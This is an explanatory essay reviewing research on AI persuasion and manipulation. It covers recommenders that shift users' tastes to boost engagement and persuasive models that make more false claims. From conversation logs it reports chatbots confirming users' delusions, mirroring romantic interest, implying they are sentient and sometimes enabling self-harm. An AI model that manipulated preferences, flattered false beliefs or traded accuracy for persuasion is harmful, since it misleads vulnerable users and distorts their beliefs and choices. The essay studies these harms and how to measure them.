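The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving people towards tastes that were easier to serve. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss a company might not accept voluntarily. The researchers had also made users with certain tastes more predictable, which made this result easier to get. Both papers show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it operates in real products.

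### Changed compared with what?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first time an AI shows him one, he values it at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. If leaving Bob alone is worth 0, the total after n items is:

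−100 + 100(n − 1)

The AI loses by showing one item, breaks even at two and gains from the third onwards. The paper proves more generally that, in simple cases like this one, a system with a long enough horizon will always change a person if doing so leads to a higher average reward afterwards.

Longer horizons can also reduce harm. A system scored on a single click is rewarded for showing clickbait, but if it is scored over a year, the trust it loses also counts against it.

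It is hard to say whether the AI has wronged Bob, because he would have objected beforehand but would be pleased afterwards. If we judged by his original views, we would count all learning as damage. A therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a client's original preferences, for example, might keep encouraging the unhealthy thoughts the client arrived with. But if we judged by his final views, we would approve of any manipulation that worked.

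A third option is to compare Bob with how he would have changed without the AI. Nobody can observe that, so the 2022 simulations approximated it with a recommender that showed random items. Under this comparison, an AI also gets no credit for helping people change in ways they welcome. Carroll and colleagues find flaws in all eight possible rules they examine. The most cautious rule allows only influence that every version of the person would accept, which in Bob's case means the AI does nothing.

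A year-long trial of a chatbot could give different answers depending on its control group, which might be people with no chatbot, people with a less heavily optimised one, or people who see a human adviser. Researchers can avoid some disputes over the results by measuring outcomes that almost nobody wants, such as losing money to fraud. They could also ask participants at the start which changes in themselves they would regret.

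### Predicting the long term from the short term

Companies rarely wait a year for the result of a test. They predict it from early measurements, known as surrogates. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a standard method, the surrogate index, which combines several early measurements into one prediction:

index = average long-term outcome of past users with the same early measurements and background

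estimated long-term effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

Suppose that, among past users, each extra point of first-week satisfaction is associated with 4 more points of wellbeing a year later. If a new version raises first-week satisfaction by half a point, the predicted long-term effect is a 2-point increase in wellbeing.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions that the method needs. The experiment's treated and untreated groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through what the early measurements capture. And the relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the experiment as in the past data.

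Manipulation could easily break the last two. Suppose the new version raises satisfaction by flattering people, but also encourages some to drop friends who disagree with them. If losing friends lowers average wellbeing by 5 points, the true effect is 2 − 5 = −3, but the index still predicts +2. Researchers couldn't detect this error from the past data if earlier users were satisfied because the answers were good.

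A surrogate becomes even less reliable when a company tries to raise it directly. Sigerson and colleagues describe how a team might learn that activity after seven days predicts activity after 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days. The early measure would rise without the later benefit. Part of the link in past data can also be non-causal, because people with more free time use a service more both now and later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how early engagement can then rise while long-term retention falls, a result known as the surrogate paradox.

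The method can work well for ordinary business outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the effects estimated from more than a month of data were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Sigerson and colleagues report that in 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months led to the same decision 95% of the time. Their paper grew out of a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, most of whom thought short-term benefits rarely become long-term losses.

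However, the exceptions they listed included changes to content quality, which are the closest to manipulation. In one experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters. Switching off the filters against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to show adverts had the biggest impact. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

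A one-month test would therefore have favoured the worse feed. People eventually used the site less, so a company willing to wait had a commercial reason to put the filters back. But if an assistant made people dependent, their activity might stay high for years, and the assistant would look like a success even in a two-year test of activity.

An opinion rating taken after ten minutes of chat is also a surrogate when researchers use it to predict what people will believe or do a year later. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. Research on AI manipulation has very few of these, so its short-term ratings remain largely unvalidated.

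### Size, training and instructions

Short studies are better suited to comparing models, because researchers can give many models the same task. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested short political messages written by 24 models on 25,982 Americans. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. The best-fitting curve predicted that a model ten times the assumed size of the largest would be less than 1 percentage point more persuasive. One possible reason is that the largest models already wrote coherent, relevant messages every time, which left little room to improve coherence or relevance.

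Conversation seems to give models more room to improve. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers measured how much each of these changes added to the AI's effect on opinions:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's main training | +1.6 |
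| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but trained further | +3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | +0.4 |

The figure for size is an average. Among models that companies had already refined in their own ways, the estimate was only +0.3 points, and the true effect could easily be zero. Training and instructions mattered more, and both can be changed for little money. When a second model picked the best of its drafts, a small open model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, as much as the older version of GPT-4o. So testing a model as released doesn't show how persuasive someone else could make it.

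One month after a chat with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. In the debater experiments, about 14% remained after ten months. If both effects followed the same pattern, they faded quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose 14% of each effect is permanent, and the rest fades at a constant weekly rate that leaves 40% of the total after a month. Eight weekly chats with an initial effect of 0.1 SD each would then add up to about 0.43 SD, roughly midway between the low and high estimates of 0.20 and 0.69 SD. This is only a rough guide because the studies used different people, models and issues.

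The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive conditions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

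The false claims may be a side effect of the extra persuasion rather than its cause. Telling one model to invent information made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. People may not notice the errors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If companies or campaigns make future models more persuasive in the same way, people could come to hold more false beliefs even if nobody tells the models to lie.

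### Are newer models more persuasive?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. In August, chatbots arguing for cheaper college fees for undocumented immigrants raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advert. In earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, older models had been no more persuasive than adverts.

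The researchers conclude that gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. That is plausible, but their own results show how hard it is to establish. The table gives each model's effect on opinions about the US minimum wage, with a margin of error of 2 to 3 points on every figure:

| Company | Model in August | Effect (points) | Model in November | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
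| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 10.7 |

Grok 4 appeared in both rounds, and its effect fell by 2 points. One possible reason is that in August the chatbot always argued against a higher minimum wage, while in November it argued against whatever the participant believed. A change in design can therefore change the results about as much as a new generation of models.

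Using Grok 4 as a fixed point of comparison also partly solves this problem. Claude's lead over it grew from 3.2 points to 6.0, Gemini's grew from 1.4 to 2.9, and OpenAI's model went from 1.0 behind to 3.8 ahead. This suggests that the newer models were more persuasive, although the change of design could have affected some models more than others. General ability doesn't fully explain the differences, since Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall despite scoring about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on a difficult test of expert knowledge.

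The comparison between models also depends on the instructions they are given. In November, telling Claude to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points across both issues, but the same instruction cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with a plain instruction, but the least persuasive with the instruction that had worked best in the earlier British experiments. A developer that tests each new model only with its predecessor's best instructions could badly underestimate how persuasive the new model is.

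Combining studies from different years doesn't isolate the effect of more capable models. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), early studies tended to find AI somewhat less persuasive than people, and adding later ones brought the two about level. But the later studies also used more conversation and personalisation, so better models may not explain the trend.

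Researchers could establish a more convincing trend by testing every new model alongside the same old one, with several sets of instructions and participants assigned at random. If about half of participants support a policy, detecting a 2-percentage-point improvement (0.04 SD) requires 10,000 people per model, or fewer if researchers also measure opinions beforehand. Such a trend could support a cautious forecast for the next model in the same kind of conversation. It would be weak evidence about an AI that plans over weeks, chooses when to raise a subject or contacts people on its own, because the experiments don't let models do these things.

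### The limits of attention

In the experiments against expert persuaders, AI won largely by making more claims. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Each doubling of the claims raised persuasiveness by about the same number of points, so further gains need more and more text.

People can read only so much text in a conversation. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which take about seven minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. That is half the length of the median conversation, which lasts 14 minutes. Four times as many claims at the same density would take nearly half an hour to read. A more capable model could get round this limit by choosing better claims or fitting more of them into fewer words, but nobody knows how much it would gain.

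The total effect of AI persuasion may be limited more by how many people have the conversation than by how persuasive the AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that digital content varies far more in audience size than in persuasiveness. Moving from the average AI in the British experiments to the most persuasive combination would raise the effect on those who take part by about 70%, while increasing the share of users who have such conversations from 1% to 5% would raise the total effect fivefold.

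People's limited attention could therefore limit the effect of better models on political persuasion for some time. It limits an assistant less when people already consult it every day, and less still if the developer has trained it to keep them talking for months.

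## What do records of real use show that experiments cannot?

AI companies have conversation logs from people who consult an assistant every day for months. The logs contain both sides of each exchange, and nobody in them is trying to please a researcher. Some of the users are ending a marriage or losing touch with reality, and one-session studies would exclude or never recruit them. But a log shows only what people and the AI wrote, which makes it hard to tell what the AI caused.

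### How researchers study a million conversations

No team can read a million conversations, and most users would not want their conversations read. Researchers usually draw a random sample and have a language model label each conversation using written definitions. To find out what the labelled conversations are like, they have a model describe each one, use software to group similar descriptions, and have a model summarise each group without identifying anyone. People then read only the summaries. Anthropic's tool for this is Clio. Some researchers also link the labels to survey answers from the same users.

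As with the figures for political conversations, a rate per conversation doesn't show how many people are affected. If one user has 99 conversations and 99 others have one each, about half of a random sample of conversations will come from that one user.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs about reality, their value judgements or their actions. A log rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm. One Claude model screened out all but 110,233 conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe":

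| Potential distortion | What "severe" means | Severe | Moderate or severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes things up | 1 in 1,300 | At least 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | At least 0.5% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | At least 0.9% | 0.018% |

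The figure of 1 in 6,000 comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. The minimums for "moderate or severe" follow from the number of conversations the researchers summarised. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis, and potential distortion was more common when the user was vulnerable.

The rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health, had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate would fall if more people used Claude for programming, even if its relationship advice stayed the same.

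Claude rarely invented falsehoods and far more often endorsed what the user already believed, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED" in reply to claims of being stalked by a government agency. Users also asked it to judge their partners or write messages for them, and many seemed to send its drafts unchanged. A few later said they regretted sending them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it, even when they had ended a relationship or lost money because of it.

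The users asked for agreement or instructions, and they rarely pushed back. An experiment in which researchers tell an AI to argue against participants would miss this kind of influence.

Sharma and colleagues studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which people had acted against their own values got a much lower share, probably because users were expressing regret. The ratings don't show whether the same users would have preferred a more careful reply.

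Training on such ratings could make the problem worse, but a test of Anthropic's own standard preference model (a model trained to score replies) did not clearly show this. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 test conversations that might invite disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. They then used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 draft replies to each conversation. Choosing replies this way did not noticeably change the share that were disempowering.

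Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase continued over several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. It also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain it either.

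The people giving ratings may have changed too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations (2%) are disempowering. If the model improves and 300 complaints about faulty answers disappear, the same 20 become 2.9% of the remaining 700. Sharma and colleagues consider this possibility, along with users becoming more willing to confide in Claude, and don't attribute the trend to any single cause.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

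In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked for signs of loneliness, affection and dependence in over 3 million conversations. They concentrated on ChatGPT's voice mode and compared random voice users with "power users", people who had been among the top 1,000 voice users on at least one day. They also surveyed both groups and got 4,076 responses.

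Emotional use was concentrated in a few people. Among about 6,000 power users who chatted mainly in English, most showed any given sign of it in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly among the top tenth of these users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

The survey helped check the labels. Among about 400 people who answered it and chatted mostly in English, those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of affection and support-seeking. Over three months, most power users' emotional use stayed level or declined, while a small group's increased. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or something in those people's lives caused the increase.

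### Long histories from people who were harmed

Independent researchers have fewer logs but can study each person more closely. The 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations. With complete histories, the researchers could see which behaviors tended to follow others. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

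Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romance might have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in a conversation might have become romantic. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. No ethics board would approve an experiment designed to produce such conversations.

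### No comparison group

Logs don't show what would have happened without the AI, or with a different one. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner might otherwise have asked an astrologer, or a friend who agreed with everything they said.

The work by Phang and colleagues shows that a simple comparison of usage logs can mislead. On the real platform, most emotional signs were 3–10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the randomised trial of voice and text that Fang and colleagues also reported, the AI's messages showed emotional signs more often in text. The trial set topics for many participants and the labelling method differed slightly, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the difference in the logs probably came from who chose to use voice and what they used it for, rather than from voice itself.

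### The rest of the user's life

Conversation logs don't show what users do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if someone expressed it in the same conversation. They say their rates of actual distortion are therefore probably too low. A few of the cases they counted could also be wrong, because a person who tells Claude "I'll send this" may not send it.

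Users, relatives and friends can sometimes report what happened after a chat. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, and the researchers judged that 102 involved delusions. Such reports can't show how common these outcomes are.

### Small labelling errors

False alarms, which make OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis uncertain, could also distort the Claude figures. The model labelled 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140, as having severe potential for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave this label to one in 200 of the other conversations that passed the screening, about 550 of the reported cases, or nearly half, would be false alarms. At one in 100, nearly all the reported cases would be false alarms.

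Sharma and colleagues compared the model's labels with one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time, which is good agreement for subjective ratings. But if the model makes a particular mistake once in 200 conversations, a sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of containing it (1 − 0.995^50). The screening step also wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

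Researchers can most reliably remove false alarms by reading every flagged message. In the delusion study, they did this for the most sensitive labels and confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones. Reading flagged messages doesn't recover the ones the model missed, and a company that has promised not to read its users' conversations can't easily do it.

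### What companies choose to release

Anthropic published several results that reflect badly on its product, including the high ratings and the upward trend, and it shared its labelling instructions so that others could use them. But outsiders can't check the labels against the original conversations, and they don't know which studies companies have left unpublished. Results from different companies are also hard to compare because companies define and count problems differently.

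The delusion study recommends that companies share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities. It includes borderline cases in this recommendation because early warning signs are hard to identify from disasters alone. It also recommends that companies publish the results of safety experiments, whatever the outcome.

### Finding out what the AI caused

A company can learn more about cause if it launches a feature in some places before others. Researchers can then estimate:

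effect = change where the feature launched − change where it had not yet launched

Suppose Canada gets a memory feature in March and Australia gets it in June. By the end of May, the share of conversations in which people ask the AI to make a decision has risen from 4% to 6% in Canada and from 4% to 5% in Australia. The estimated effect of memory is 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point. This assumes that both countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers can partly check by comparing their earlier trends. A staggered launch like this could have shown whether the new Claude models caused the increase in 2025.

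Giving a feature to randomly chosen users avoids that assumption. Companies routinely do this, but Phang and colleagues argue that users should be told about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and allowed to choose whether to join. This protects users, but those who agree may not be typical. Of the 2,539 people recruited for the voice trial, only 981 completed it.

Researchers can also spoil a randomised comparison in the analysis. Phang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with the chatbot and report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. But voice may affect how long people chat, so adjusting for time could hide part of its effect. An engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. The later revision of the full trial report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

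Researchers don't have to rely on a company to share its data, because ChatGPT users can download their conversations and donate them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, going back to December 2022. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users donated their histories and answered a survey. Dated histories can show whether a belief came before the chatbot, and how the same person's conversations changed after a new model arrived. They become much stronger evidence about cause if researchers also randomly assign some donors to a different version of the assistant.

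The main weakness is that most people don't donate their chats. Of the 2,884 participants in the study from which Sehgal and colleagues later recruited, 767 completed it and shared their histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats with people who didn't. Donors tended to be single, to have used chatbots for longer and to confide in them more, while people with higher wellbeing or more intensive use were less likely to donate. The researchers adjusted their results using a statistical model of who donates, but such a model can't fully correct for unmeasured differences.

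Donors may also leave out their most embarrassing conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used 553 transcripts chosen by the Replika and Character.AI users who donated them. Only 145 were left after the researchers removed very short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

### If AI is so persuasive, where are the effects?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the laboratory results don't carry over to the real world. If AI really out-persuades champion debaters, then every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, and we should see the results. Tadepalli looks for them in politics and on social media and finds almost nothing:

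- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 US midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.
- When one campaign had chatbots text voters, 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those kept chatting for an hour or more.
- OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

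Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people in experiments, but thinks the hard part is getting their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. Linch bases this estimate more on the apparent lack of real-world effects than on the experiments.

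The advertising evidence is weak. AI-generated adverts are still adverts, so we can infer little about conversations from their failure. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the adverts, and polls would already have counted anyone the adverts persuaded before the pollsters called.

The text messages are a better test, and their failure is what we would expect from the laboratory results. If a campaign texts 100,000 voters, about 1,700 reply and 170–340 chat for an hour or more. Even if the AI moved all 1,700 by 12.9 points, its immediate effect in the debater experiments, the average voter on the list would move by only 0.2 points. So the poor result shows that few people reply, but not whether the AI persuades those who do. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is more informative because it measured both reach and persuasion, and weak persuasion explained more of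 its small effect than limited reach did.

Tadepalli and Simon are probably right that AI persuasion has not transformed elections. If an AI could move most voters by 10 points, someone would have noticed. But smaller effects could easily go unseen. If a fifth of voters used a slanted assistant and it changed one in 100 of their votes, it would move 0.2% of all votes. That is enough to decide a very close race but far less than the four-point polling error. Even if users and non-users were otherwise alike, detecting a 1-point difference between them would take about 40,000 people per group by the 16/d² rule. If two parties used equally effective chatbots, their effects could also cancel out in the election result.

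People may also fail to notice AI influence. The University of Zurich's AI accounts, one of which posed as a trauma counsellor, argued on Reddit for four months, and "no one noticed", according to Eagleman in *when the bots came to debate*. OpenAI's reports cover only the operations it caught, and clumsy operations are presumably easier to catch.

Slow influence is harder still to detect. If assistants moved public opinion by half a point a year, the change would look like any other social trend, and there would soon be few non-users left for comparison. Log studies in which a model labels one conversation at a time could also miss it. For example, if an assistant always slightly favoured the same bank, each answer would look reasonable on its own.

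A lack of known cases is much weaker evidence against AI manipulation in private advice, which Tadepalli doesn't claim to cover, than in fraud. Fraud victims' payments leave records, so if AI made scammers much more persuasive, banks and police should see a larger share of scammers' targets sending money, or larger losses per victim. Nobody counts the relationships that end on a chatbot's recommendation, though the difficulty of seeing such an effect isn't evidence that it exists.
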